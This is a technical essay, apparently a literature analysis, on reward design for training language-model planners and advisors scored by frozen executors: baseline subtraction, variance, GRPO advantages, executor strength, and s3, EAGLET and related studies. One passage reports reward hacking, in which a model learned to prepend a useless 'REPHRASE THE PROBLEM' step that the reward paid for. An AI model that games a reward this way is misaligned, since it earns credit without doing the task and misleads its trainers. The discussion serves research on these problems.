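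Much of this noise is harmless if all plans in a group share the same baseline runs. Suppose the executor was unlucky in those runs and the estimate of q₀ came out 0.3 too low. Every plan then looks 0.3 better than it is, and the error cancels along with the baseline. If the executor repeats the baseline runs for each plan, each plan gets a different error and nothing cancels. The variance of the difference between plans a and b is

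shared baseline: (qₐ(1 − qₐ) + q_b(1 − q_b)) / K

separate baselines: (qₐ(1 − qₐ) + q_b(1 − q_b) + 2q₀(1 − q₀)) / K

For a group of eight plans, with every success rate at one half, this gives:

| Arrangement | Runs per task | Standard deviation of the difference between two plans |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs per plan, three baseline runs repeated for each plan | 48 | 0.58 |
| Three runs per plan, three shared baseline runs | 27 | 0.41 |
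| Six runs per plan, no baseline | 48 | 0.29 |

Repeating the baseline runs takes extra computation and makes the comparison worse. It would be better to use that computation to run the executor more often with each plan.

Combining repeated baselines with a threshold is especially wasteful on easy tasks. For a task with q₀ = 0.9, the completion reward needs 36 runs with each plan before the expected difference between the perfect and the useless plan is twice its standard error. The signed difference with repeated baselines needs 108 pairs of runs for each plan, and the thresholded gain needs about 6,900 pairs.

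*Correct Is Not Enough* does not make clear whether TraceLift's executor repeats its baseline runs for each reasoning trace. This matters for the paper's comparison of one, three and five runs, because the number of runs affects the noise more when each trace has its own baseline runs.

### Rewards in which the baseline survives

The cancellation depends on adding the same number to every reward in a group, so any step that makes the baseline count differently for different plans breaks it. Multiplying the gain by another score does this. Suppose an executor succeeds half the time alone, and a judge also scores each plan's quality from 0 to 1:

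| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the plan | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Quality score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Success rate × quality | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Marginal gain × quality | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Subtracting the baseline makes plan B win because it helps more, whereas plan A would otherwise win because it reads better. The subtraction therefore changes what the planner learns from a reward such as TraceLift's, which contains a product of this kind. If the judge gives every plan the same score, the baseline cancels again.

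When the gain is multiplied by another score, an error in the baseline can change which plan ranks higher, even if both plans share the same baseline runs. Suppose the executor in this example makes three baseline runs and succeeds only once. The estimated baseline is then 0.33 instead of 0.5, and the products become 0.24 for plan A and 0.23 for plan B, so plan A ranks higher even though it is less helpful. A developer who multiplies the gain by another score therefore has more reason to estimate the baseline precisely than one who only subtracts it.

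Using several executors makes a difference only if the reward also includes a threshold. The sum of two executors' signed gains is the sum of their completion rates minus a constant, so the baselines don't affect the order of the plans. If the gains are thresholded, each executor adds q(1 − q₀) to the sum on average. Its baseline then sets how much its success counts, which can change the order of the plans. EAGLET's reward has this form, with a weak and a strong executor.

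The baseline also matters when developers compare plans for different tasks. Suppose they keep every plan with a completion rate above 70% as an example for a planner to imitate. They would keep a useless plan for a task that the executor solves 90% of the time without a plan, and discard a plan that raised success on a hard task from 10% to 60%. A cutoff based on marginal gain would discard the first plan and keep the second.

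The same rule applies to comparing planners. If two planners write plans for the same tasks and the same executor, subtracting the baseline lowers both averages equally and doesn't change the difference between them. If the executors differ, completion rates mostly reflect the executors. In Si and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 55.5 with MPO's plans and GPT-5 averaged 85.1, but the plans raised Llama's score by 16.0 points and barely raised GPT-5's.

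### Deciding whether to plan at all

A planner that must always write a plan has no use for knowing that the executor would have done just as well alone. A system that can choose not to plan does. If writing a plan costs c, measured in the same units as the reward, planning is worthwhile when

q − q₀ > c

The system can still learn whether to plan without subtracting the baseline, as long as it tries both options. An attempt without a plan earns q₀ on average and an attempt with one earns q − c, so comparing the two rewards already accounts for the baseline.

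In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) define a "planning advantage" as an agent's expected reward after making a new plan minus its expected reward if it continues with the old one. This has the same form as marginal gain, with the old plan as the default. But they never calculate it during training. They reward a single model, which both plans and acts, for success at the task and subtract a penalty for each token of its plans.

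The first experiments tested how often an untrained agent should plan. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and, in a separate task, searched for a route through a partly visible graph. In both tasks, it did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the graph task, the agent that planned at every step also doubled back most often, which suggests that it kept abandoning old plans for new ones. Asking a model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan always or never.

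Paglieri and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Crafter, first by having it imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at various intervals, and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent did better than one that had imitated the same actions with the plans removed. It also slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 to 0.379, while producing 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, however, the agent that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned. A model can learn when to use plans from task reward, but in this case it first needed examples of useful plans.

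*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports a similar result with an even simpler reward, 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 for failing. The agent had learned from demonstrations either to think through one plan or to compare two from the start. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it combined these habits by working out one plan, checking the predicted outcome, and considering alternatives only when it needed them. Nobody told it which puzzles needed more thought, and the reward contained no baseline.

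As both of these agents learn, their success without a plan changes. When Paglieri and colleagues raised the penalty for planning, their agent wrote fewer plans with little loss in performance, perhaps because it had learned to act well without writing them down. A developer who measured q₀ only at the start of such training would soon be subtracting an outdated number, a problem that doesn't arise with frozen executors.

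In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) studied a changing baseline directly, using navigation tasks and small neural networks instead of language models. Their agent chooses between a reactive policy, which picks the next action immediately, and a planner that looks k steps ahead. Every action takes 1 unit of time, and planning takes a further αk units. If α is 0.2, for example, a five-step plan takes 1 unit to make and 5 to carry out, so it saves time only if the reactive policy would need more than 6 steps to get equally far.

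The agent can't try both planning and reacting each time it has to choose, so it needs an estimate of how well the reactive policy would do. Labiosa and Hanna trained several copies of that policy and measured uncertainty by how much the copies disagreed. The agent learned to plan when uncertainty was high, and it reached its goals faster than agents that always planned or never did. As the reactive policy improved, the agent planned less and eventually stopped planning. For a language-model system, a similar estimate could show when to call the planner without running the executor twice on every task. The estimate would have to predict failure well, which is harder for long tasks than for a single movement.

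### Choosing what to train on

Developers can also use the baseline to choose training tasks. The clearest example is *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a search system that finds documents to help answer questions. A model called the searcher writes queries, reads the results, selects up to three documents from each round and decides when to stop. A frozen model called the generator then answers the question using those documents. The searcher corresponds to the planner, the generator to the executor and the documents to the plan.

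Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is the generator's accuracy with the searcher's documents minus its accuracy with the top three results from a simple search on the original question. Accuracy on each question is 1 if the response contains a correct answer, or if a language model judges that it does, and 0 otherwise.

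Jiang and colleagues calculated the baseline before training and kept only the questions where it was 0. This cut the training set from 169,615 questions to 70,286. On every remaining question, the reward is

accuracy with the searcher's documents − 0 = accuracy with the searcher's documents

So although the reward has the form of a marginal gain, the searcher trained on plain accuracy. The baseline affected only which questions it trained on. A thresholded gain with one stored baseline run per question would have had the same effect, because it gives 0 to every search on a question that the generator already answers correctly.

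The filter saves computation because about 59% of the original questions needed no better search, and on many of those every reasonable set of documents would have earned the same reward. But it doesn't pick out the questions that are most useful for training. GRPO, for instance, learns only when some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. In a group of four, this happens 87.5% of the time if the success rate is 50%, but only about 8% of the time if it is 2%. A question that the generator gets wrong whatever documents it receives passes the filter but gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Selecting questions by how much the results vary between searches would address this directly, but it would require running several searches on each question.

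The filter also removes every question on which the searcher could do harm, because it keeps only those the generator gets wrong with the default documents. The searcher therefore never trains on a question where poor documents turn a right answer into a wrong one, and nothing in the reward discourages this. s3 may limit this risk by starting each search with the results for the original question, which gives the searcher the default documents from the beginning. When Jiang and colleagues removed this step, accuracy fell on all six general benchmarks, including from 62.4% to 57.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

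A filter based on one run is also unreliable if the generator samples its answers. If the generator has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly with the default documents, it would get about 500 wrong in that run, and these would pass the filter with a recorded baseline of 0. A searcher that returned the same documents would then earn an average reward of 0.5 on them, although its true gain is 0. With PPO or GRPO this mostly wastes training time, but reporting the average reward as a measure of improvement would badly overstate the gain.

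Jiang and colleagues trained a searcher based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 20 steps of PPO, using about 2,400 questions. They compared it with the default search and with Search-R1, an earlier system that trained one model on about 170,000 questions to search and answer together. To test only the quality of the search, they gave the documents that Search-R1 found to the same frozen generators. Average accuracy on six sets of general questions was:

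| Generator | Default search | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Although the searcher trained with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as its generator, it improved on the default search by 7 to 8 points with all three generators, and on Search-R1 by 1 to 2 points. On five sets of medical questions, with a collection that included medical texts, s3 averaged 76.6%, compared with 74.6% for the default search and 71.8% for Search-R1. Training s3 took 114 minutes, compared with an estimated 3,780 minutes for Search-R1.

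The results show small signs of harm. On MMLU-Med, a set of 1,089 medical questions, s3 scored 76.0% using Wikipedia, compared with 77.9% for the default search. With the larger collection, the scores were 78.3% and 78.8%. The drops are about 21 and 5 questions, so chance could explain them. But answers that s3 corrected offset those it spoiled, so on any of the benchmarks it could have spoiled more than the scores show.

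The filter explains only a small part of the difference in training data between s3 and Search-R1. It kept 41% of the questions, so a random sample of about 5,800 unfiltered questions would have included 2,400 that passed. That sample is 2.4 times the size of s3's training set, whereas Search-R1's was about 70 times the size. The systems also differ in other ways. Search-R1 had to learn to answer as well as to search, and its reward required an exact match with the reference answer.

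The way of scoring answers made a large difference in Jiang and colleagues' tests. On general questions, s3 averaged 58.9% when trained with their usual measure but 50.5% when trained with an exact-match reward, slightly below the default search's 51.1%. Their other ablations removed the selection of documents or the opening search. They didn't train s3 on unfiltered questions in any ablation, so the experiments don't show how much the filter contributed. The experiments can't show a benefit from the subtraction either, because the baseline score was zero on the questions used for training.

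## Why a reward from one executor can mislead

Si and colleagues have a second objection to the completion reward, which subtracting a baseline doesn't answer. A reward from a single executor depends on that executor's skill, which they argue can teach the planner "false patterns". In their example, a capable executor receives a poor plan, finishes the task by doing its own planning, and so gives the poor plan a high reward.

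### From a capable executor to a false lesson

The reward depends on the executor as well as the plan. A capable executor can succeed despite a poor plan. The plan then gets a high reward, and the planner wrongly learns that it was good.

The reward almost certainly depends on the executor. MPO's plans, for example, raised one executor's ALFWorld score by 23.8 points and another's by 7.4.

Capable executors can also succeed despite useless guidance. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write advice for larger ones. When they paired OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with an advisor trained to help with the length of reviews, the irrelevant advice did not lower the model's scores on mathematics, translation and code. Bad advice about the task itself can lower them. On a benchmark of tax calculations, the older GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of answers right alone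 but only 52.0% when an untrained advisor commented on its first attempt.

A useless plan can earn a high reward. If an executor succeeds 90% of the time with such a plan, the plan's average completion reward is 0.9. This doesn't necessarily teach the planner something false, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward between plans for the same task.

Training would favor poor plans only if the executor did better with them than with good ones. There is no reason to expect this from a more skilled executor, because skill moves the success rates of all plans toward 100%, which shrinks the differences between them without reversing them. Si and colleagues trained a planner on one executor's completion rate for comparison, but they used the weaker of their two executors, so the result is weak evidence about capable ones.

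### One unlucky run among eight good plans

A planner can still learn something false by chance. Suppose it writes eight equally good plans, and the executor succeeds with seven and fails with one because it happened to take a wrong turn. The mean reward is 7/8 = 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.33. The advantages are

successful plans: (1 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ +0.38

failed plan: (0 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ −2.65

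The update makes the failed plan less likely, along with any wording that sets it apart from the other plans. If only that plan started with the armchair, the planner becomes less likely to suggest armchairs.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how often a group contains both successes and failures. For G attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

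1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If eight plans are equally good, chance alone gives them different rewards in 99% of groups when the executor succeeds half the time, in 57% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and in 8% when it succeeds 99% of the time. A more capable executor therefore produces these chance differences less often, but each one has a larger effect on the failed plan, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a lone failure.

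Like the chance differences in MPO's preference pairs, these errors should largely cancel over many tasks. If the plans differ in quality, the worse ones tend to fail more often. For example, if four plans succeed 99% of the time and four succeed 95% of the time, and exactly one of the eight fails, it is one of the worse four in 84% of cases. The planner learns slowly from such groups, but on average it learns to favor the better plans.

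Errors in the reward may not cancel out if the training set is small or the executor is deterministic. A small change in a plan's wording can still change what a deterministic executor does, and rerunning a failed plan produces the same failure. Only tests on other tasks or with other executors can then show that the wording was harmless.

Subtracting a baseline lowers all eight rewards equally, so it doesn't help the unlucky plan. Running the executor several times with each plan does help if the executor samples its words. Asawa and colleagues describe this option and call a reward from a single run a high-variance estimate, but they found repeated runs too expensive. By their count, 200 training examples, 20 passes through the data and groups of eight already require 32,000 calls to the executor, and averaging over N runs multiplies that by N.

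### Four faults with different repairs

Several different problems can make a single executor's reward unreliable, and a repair for one may do nothing for another:

| Fault | What happens | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned credit | The executor would have succeeded without the plan | A baseline run, or comparison with other plans for the same task |
| Ceiling | A strong executor succeeds with good and poor plans alike | A weaker executor or harder tasks |
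| Floor | A weak executor fails with good and poor plans alike | A stronger executor, easier tasks or partial credit |
| Tailoring | The plan works because it suits one model's habits | Other executors |

Si and colleagues' example of the capable executor involves both unearned credit and a ceiling. Their phrase "false patterns" fits tailoring better, because tailored plans do help that executor but would not help other models.

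### A reward for rephrasing the problem

Unearned credit has led a model to learn a false lesson in practice. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models to solve mathematics problems and rewarded individual reasoning steps as well as the final answer. They judged each step by how often another model, called the prover, would reach the right answer if it continued from that point. They trained a separate model to predict the prover's success, to avoid running the prover at every step.

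Setlur and colleagues compared two ways of turning this into a reward: the prover's success rate after the step, and the change in that rate from before the step to after it, which they call progress. When they used the success rate itself, the model learned to start its answers with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This accomplishes nothing, but a prover that could solve the problem before the step can still solve it afterwards, so the step received a positive reward. In one example, the model went on to answer −2 when the correct answer was −12. If the reward is progress, the empty step gets about 0.

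This is close to what Si and colleagues fear, and subtracting a baseline fixed it. That fix is consistent with the proof that a shared baseline cancels. Setlur and colleagues note that the two rewards would lead to the same update if training compared every possible step at each point. Real training samples only some steps, and without the subtraction the updates were noisy enough for the model to get stuck in a useless behavior. With whole plans, unearned credit is therefore mainly a risk for methods that have neither GRPO's group mean nor PPO's learned baseline.

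### Executors that are too strong or too weak

The effect of a ceiling or a floor is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a planner writes four good and four poor plans for a task. The table shows how often the group has mixed results, and how many runs of each plan it takes before the expected difference between a good and a poor plan is twice its standard error:

| Executor | Success with good plans | Success with poor plans | Groups with mixed results | Runs needed per plan |
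|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 1% | 22% | 144 |
| Middling | 70% | 40% | 99% | 20 |
| Strong | 99% | 95% | 22% | 144 |

Subtracting a baseline can't recover what the strong executor hides, because the good and poor plans would still be only 4 points apart.

Trained planners' results show ceiling effects. EAGLET's plans raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average by 19.9 points and GPT-5's by only 3.6, but GPT-5 had less room to improve. The plans recovered 33% of the points Llama was missing without a plan and 23% of those GPT-5 was missing, so the gap between the two executors is much smaller by this measure.

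Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, studied this more systematically. They trained a small model to write hints for larger models that answer questions about images, and measured the gain for 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The hints added 1.0 point on average in the four combinations where the model already scored at least 85%, and 6.2 points in the other 13. Yet they corrected at least as large a share of the stronger models' errors as of the weaker models'. The stronger models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct, so a small gain in such a model's score doesn't show that the hints are poor.

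Setlur and colleagues had already analysed the same problem for single reasoning steps. A very strong prover can reach the answer from almost any point, even after a wrong or pointless step, so its success rate barely changes from step to step. A very weak prover's success rate also barely changes, because it fails from almost any point. Using the model being trained as its own prover doesn't help either, because measuring progress by its own success rate gives the same update as rewarding only the final answer.

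One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give it K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, the success rate becomes 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For a good step that raises the chance of success in a single attempt from 10% to 30%, this gives:

| Attempts (K) | Success before the step | Success after the step | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
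| 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 32 points |
| 4 | 34% | 76% | 42 points |
| 32 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |

The best executor strength depends on the problem. If the step had raised the chance of success from 50% to 70%, the measured progress would be 20 points with one attempt but only about 5 with four.

In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, provers of intermediate strength worked best. When progress scores guided a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model in searching for solutions, a prover that made four attempts worked better than one that made two or 32. Among single models, the best prover for the 27-billion-parameter model was the 9-billion one rather than another copy of itself. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion model was the best prover for training both itself and the 9-billion model, although both soon became better than the prover. Adding progress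 to the reward improved accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding the final answer alone.

In Setlur and colleagues' theory, a prover should distinguish between the steps that the model in training actually produces, without ranking them too differently from how that model's own chances of success would rank them. A weaker model can meet both conditions. *Rewarding Progress* evaluates steps rather than plans, and its prover continues another model's reasoning instead of following advice, so the results apply to planners only by analogy.

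Later work has had mixed results with this approach. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which the prover is the best of N attempts by the model in training, so the prover improves along with the model, and its success rate can be calculated from the model's own with the formula above. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried progress rewards on finding a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task that their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. They based their provers on two models that solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs. Roughly half of the steps got a nonzero score, yet the model never learned the task, and many of its responses degenerated into repeated words or characters.

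Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. The provers may also have been too strong. Each prover took the best of four attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had a 65% chance of success, at least one would succeed up to 98% of the time.

Prakash and Buvanesh did overcome the floor with a simpler fix. They mixed in easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, and the model eventually learned the hard task from a plain reward for correct answers. Mixing in two-branch graphs didn't help, because the model learned to check only two branches and the hard graphs had ten.

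Xia and colleagues addressed the floor differently, by training a model to write hints for problems that a second model, the reasoner, had failed on every attempt. The hint writer is given the problem, a failed attempt and a reference solution, and its reward is the product of two numbers. The first is the chance of a mixed group from the formula above, which is highest when the reasoner succeeds half the time with the hint. The second falls as the reasoner's correct solutions depend more on the hint, measured by how much more probable the hint makes them. A hint to try factoring an expression should therefore get a higher reward than one that writes out the factors.

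This reward differs from marginal gain. A hint that raised the reasoner's success rate from 0% to 100% would have the largest possible marginal gain, but Xia and colleagues give it a reward of 0 because the reasoner learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. They want to train a reasoner that no longer needs hints, and theirs outperformed reasoners trained with GRPO alone or with earlier kinds of hints. Scoring the hints with a single model is appropriate here because they are meant only for that model.

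### A smaller judge for a search agent

In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the size of a frozen executor affects what a model learns from it. They trained a search agent with 3 billion parameters in two stages. In the first, the agent found documents and answered questions itself. When they analysed this kind of training in Search-R1, they found that later improvements came mainly from using documents better, not from finding better ones. In the second stage, they therefore gave the agent's documents to a frozen generator and based most of the reward on the generator's answer.

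Jiang, Shen and colleagues tried generators with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training was more stable with the larger one, but the smaller one led to better overall performance. They suggest that if a small generator can answer correctly, the documents must contain what it needs. They also suggest that its less consistent answers kept the agent from fitting one generator too closely. Both explanations are guesses. They plot the comparison but don't state the size of the difference in the text. Scores close to the maximum are unlikely to be the main reason, because the finished system averaged only 31.9% on five sets of questions even with the larger generator.

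The agent's documents helped both generators about equally. Compared with a simple search on the original question, they raised average accuracy by 5.4 points with the smaller generator and 5.3 with the larger.

### Guidance that suits one model

Tailoring is the clearest reason to score plans with more than one executor. Suppose an executor tends to stop early unless its plan ends with "check that the task is complete". Plans with that sentence would work better for this executor, so they would still earn higher rewards even with a baseline and repeated runs. The sentence might not help another executor.

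Hou and colleagues designed their reward with this in mind. They show each hint to three models from different companies, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano, and compare each model's answer with the one it gave without a hint:

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |

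The reward is the average score over the three models. Hou and colleagues argue that averaging makes the reward less noisy, and that a hint exploiting one model's quirks will score low with the other two.

With only one model, these scores would train the hint writer exactly as plain right-or-wrong scores do. The possible scores are 1 and −0.5 on a question the model got wrong without a hint, and 0 and −1 on a question it got right. In both cases, GRPO's normalization turns them into the same advantages as 1 and 0. The comparison with the original answer matters only when the scores are averaged across models. The difference between a right and a wrong answer with the hint is then 1.5 points for a model that was wrong without it and 1 point for a model that was right. The unequal penalties therefore give more weight to helping the models that need help, much as the threshold acts as a weight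 in EAGLET's reward.

The hints only slightly helped models that had no part in the training. On A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 test questions about photographs, the three models used in training gained between 3.8 and 7.7 points, while five other models gained between 0.2 and 2.3. For Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 91.0% without hints, the hints corrected 39 answers and made 32 correct answers wrong, a net gain of seven.

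These results don't show that averaging over three models was necessary, because Hou and colleagues did not train a hint writer on a single model's scores for comparison. Most of the improvement came before they used the averaged reward, when the hint writer learned to imitate hints that had already worked. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, imitation added 4.6 points, and reinforcement learning with the averaged reward added another 1.4.

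Hou and colleagues' analysis suggests that hints for one model might still help others because models often make the same types of mistakes, and advice that corrects a shared mistake doesn't need to be tailored to each model. When two of their three models got the same question wrong, they made the same type of mistake 71% to 76% of the time, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions.

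### Advice trained on one cheap model

The strongest evidence against the need for several executors comes from Asawa and colleagues. They trained each advisor with GRPO on the results of a single inexpensive model, without subtracting a baseline. They then gave the advice to other models, including far more capable ones:

| Task | Model used in training | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8 → 76.8 | GPT-5.2: 67.2 → 85.6 |
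| Translation from Kalamang (chrF score) | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 40.2 → 45.1; GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Fixing software (average steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3; GPT-5: 8.1 → 7.1 |

Kalamang is a language with very few speakers. The chrF score measures how closely a translation matches a reference, letter by letter. In the software task, an agent had to fix faults in a program. It received a reward of 0 for a failure and between 0.5 and 1 for a success, with higher rewards for taking fewer steps. None of the models fixed noticeably fewer faults with the advice.

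The tax result is the most striking, since GPT-5.2 gained more than the model that had scored the advice, but it is also the least certain, because the test set had only 25 questions. The scores correspond to 16.8 and 21.4 correct answers, so they must be averages over repeated runs. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance on the scores but can't make 25 questions representative of tax problems in general. The advisor also commented on a first attempt, so GPT-5.2 got a second try that it didn't have when working alone. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell with the untrained advisor despite the second try, but a second try may help a stronger model more.

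Advice raised GPT-5's translation score by only 1.6 points, compared with 12.7 for GPT-4o mini. Asawa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's small gain partly to limited room for improvement, since it already scored 46.2 and a human expert scored 51.6. The advice may also have contained little that GPT-5 didn't know. With advice, all three models scored within three points of each other, which would fit the advisor mainly supplying knowledge of Kalamang that the weaker models lacked.

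The content of the advice helps explain why it transferred. Before training, the software advisor gave general instructions to locate, inspect and modify the faulty code. After training, it suggested a specific search command that would find the relevant lines. Any competent agent can use such a command, whichever model scored the advice.

The advice also showed signs of being tailored to one executor. One advisor learned how long a review each user wanted and told the writing model. Reviews by GPT-4o mini, which had scored the advice in training, earned 0.94 out of a possible 1. The advice raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.43 to 0.84, and GPT-5 also scored lower than GPT-4o mini. Asawa and colleagues say that the advice was "especially tailored" to the model used in training. MPO's planner, also trained with one executor, similarly helped other executors, but unevenly.

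Asawa and colleagues also trained an advisor to help GPT-4o mini with MATH-500, but it produced no significant improvement, which they attribute to the model already having the knowledge it needed. For the software task, they first gave Gemini 2.5 Flash five attempts at each of 100 training problems and kept only the 56 it solved at least once. Without that step, many groups would have consisted entirely of failures.

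These experiments show that a reward from one executor can produce guidance that helps many others. They don't test Si and colleagues' claim about capable executors, because the models that scored the successful advice were cheap and had plenty of room to improve. Asawa and colleagues expect training directly with frontier models to work even better, but they estimated it would cost thousands of dollars per task and did not try it.

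## Scoring plans with a weak and a strong executor

With EAGLET, Si and colleagues try to address both of their objections to the completion reward. They compare runs with and without a plan, using a weak executor called the novice and a strong one called the expert. They published the method in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

The planner starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as MPO's did. It first learns to imitate a larger model's plans after the two executors have filtered them. It then improves through reinforcement learning, in which the executors supply the scores for its own plans.

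### Two executors from one base model

The novice is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it. The expert is the same model after further training with GiGPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives separate credit to each step of a run. Working alone, the novice completes 28.4% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and the expert completes 88.6%.

Si and colleagues call such models homologous because they share an architecture and pretraining and differ only in what they learned afterwards. The two executors have the same number of parameters and can read the same amount of text, so if a plan helps only one of them, the cause is more likely a difference in skill than, say, a prompt too long for one of them. If the models were unrelated, a plan might fail with one of them because that model reasons in a different style or reacts differently to the wording, and scoring the plan would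 then mean "conflating plan quality with model preference".

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the two models receive the plan in different prompts. The novice's prompt includes a worked example and asks it to write down its thoughts before acting. The expert gets the prompt used in its GiGPO training, which has no example.

Using both a novice and an expert addresses the ceiling and the floor. The novice has room to improve on tasks that the expert always solves, and the expert may benefit from a good plan on tasks that the novice fails with any plan. But two versions of one model probably behave alike in many ways, so a plan tailored to Llama could do well with both. Hou and colleagues use three models from different companies, which protects better against tailoring but gives less control over other factors.

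The expert also complicates the claim that EAGLET is efficient to train. Si and colleagues report an eightfold reduction in training, based on about 50 iterations for the planner and about 400 for GiGPO. But EAGLET needs the GiGPO model to filter and score its plans, so a developer starting from scratch has to train both. An iteration of planner training may also take a different amount of compute from an iteration of GiGPO. The saving does apply to developers who already have an expert, or who want to help an executor they can't train, such as GPT-5.

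### Filtering the plans for imitation

DeepSeek-V3.1-Think, a reasoning model, writes the first plans. For each training task it gets the instructions, a record of a successful run and one example of a good plan. It has to reduce the run to abstract steps that would also work for similar tasks. Si and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model over GPT-5 because they wanted the planner to imitate the reasoning as well as the plan, and they couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning. The planner itself has to produce the plan from the task alone.

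Xiong and colleagues had corrected their first plans by hand. EAGLET uses a harm filter instead. Each executor attempts the task once with the plan and once without it, and the plan stays in the training set only if

score with plan ≥ score without plan, for the novice and for the expert

This takes four runs per plan, and a single drop for either executor is enough to remove the plan.

If the executors sample their output, the filter also removes some harmless plans by chance. On a task that the novice solves alone 25% of the time and the expert 88%, close to their ALFWorld averages, a useless plan will seem to hurt the novice in 0.25 × 0.75 = 19% of cases and the expert in 0.88 × 0.12 = 11%. It passes both checks in only 73% of cases. Losing about a quarter of the harmless plans wastes data but shouldn't bias the planner, because the losses are random.

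### The executor capability gain reward

In the second stage the planner writes eight plans for each task and trains with GRPO. The reward for a plan is

R = g(novice) + g(expert) + f

where, for each executor,

g = (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ if the run with the plan scores strictly higher than the run without it, and 0 otherwise

As before, n is the number of steps without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is 0.2. Si and colleagues call the sum of the two g terms the executor capability gain reward. The last term, f, is 1 if the planner puts its reasoning and its plan between the required tags and 0 otherwise.

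Running two executors once with and once without each of eight plans takes 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 runs per task, compared with 8 for the completion reward with the novice alone. Sharing one unguided run per executor across the group would reduce the 32 runs to 18. Since both executors are frozen, a developer could also store the unguided runs and reuse them whenever the task came up again.

ALFWorld allows 30 steps, and an executor that fails usually goes on until it has used them all. These are the values of g for some typical pairs of runs:

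| Without the plan | With the plan | g |
|---|---|---|
| Fails after 30 steps | Succeeds in 10 steps | 38.3 |
| Fails after 30 steps | Succeeds in 16 steps | 12.8 |
| Fails after 30 steps | Succeeds in 25 steps | 2.5 |
| Fails after 30 steps | Fails after 30 steps | 0 |
| Succeeds in 20 steps | Succeeds in 8 steps | 0 |
| Succeeds in 20 steps | Fails after 30 steps | 0 |

Si and colleagues write that when two runs are equally successful, the plan behind the shorter one gets a higher reward. On tasks that score 0 or 1, this is true only for plans that turn a failure into a success. A plan that cuts a successful run from 20 steps to 8 gets no reward, because the score was already 1 without it. A plan that makes the executor fail a task it would otherwise have completed also gets no reward, although the filter in the first stage would have rejected that plan.

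The step factor can also outweigh the difference between success and failure. Suppose that only the novice's results vary within a group. One plan rescues the task in 10 steps, another rescues it in 25, and the other six fail. The gains are 38.3, 2.5 and six zeros, with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 12.6. The group-relative advantages are

fast rescue: (38.3 − 5.1) / 12.6 ≈ +2.6

slow rescue: (2.5 − 5.1) / 12.6 ≈ −0.2

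failures: (0 − 5.1) / 12.6 ≈ −0.4

The slow rescue gets a negative advantage, so GRPO makes that plan less likely even though it turned a failure into a success. With the plain completion reward, both rescues would have had an advantage of +1.7. If the executor samples its words, equally good plans may also lead to runs of 10 and 25 steps, and the factor then magnifies the effect of chance on the reward.

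On benchmarks with partial credit, the factor can penalize thoroughness. Suppose an executor shopping on WebShop buys a poor match after 5 steps and scores 0.5. With one plan, it compares more products, takes 12 steps and scores 1.0, so the plan earns 1.2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.28. With another, it still takes 5 steps and scores 0.6, so the plan earns 1. The second plan earns more than three times as much reward as the first, although it improves the score by only a fifth as much.

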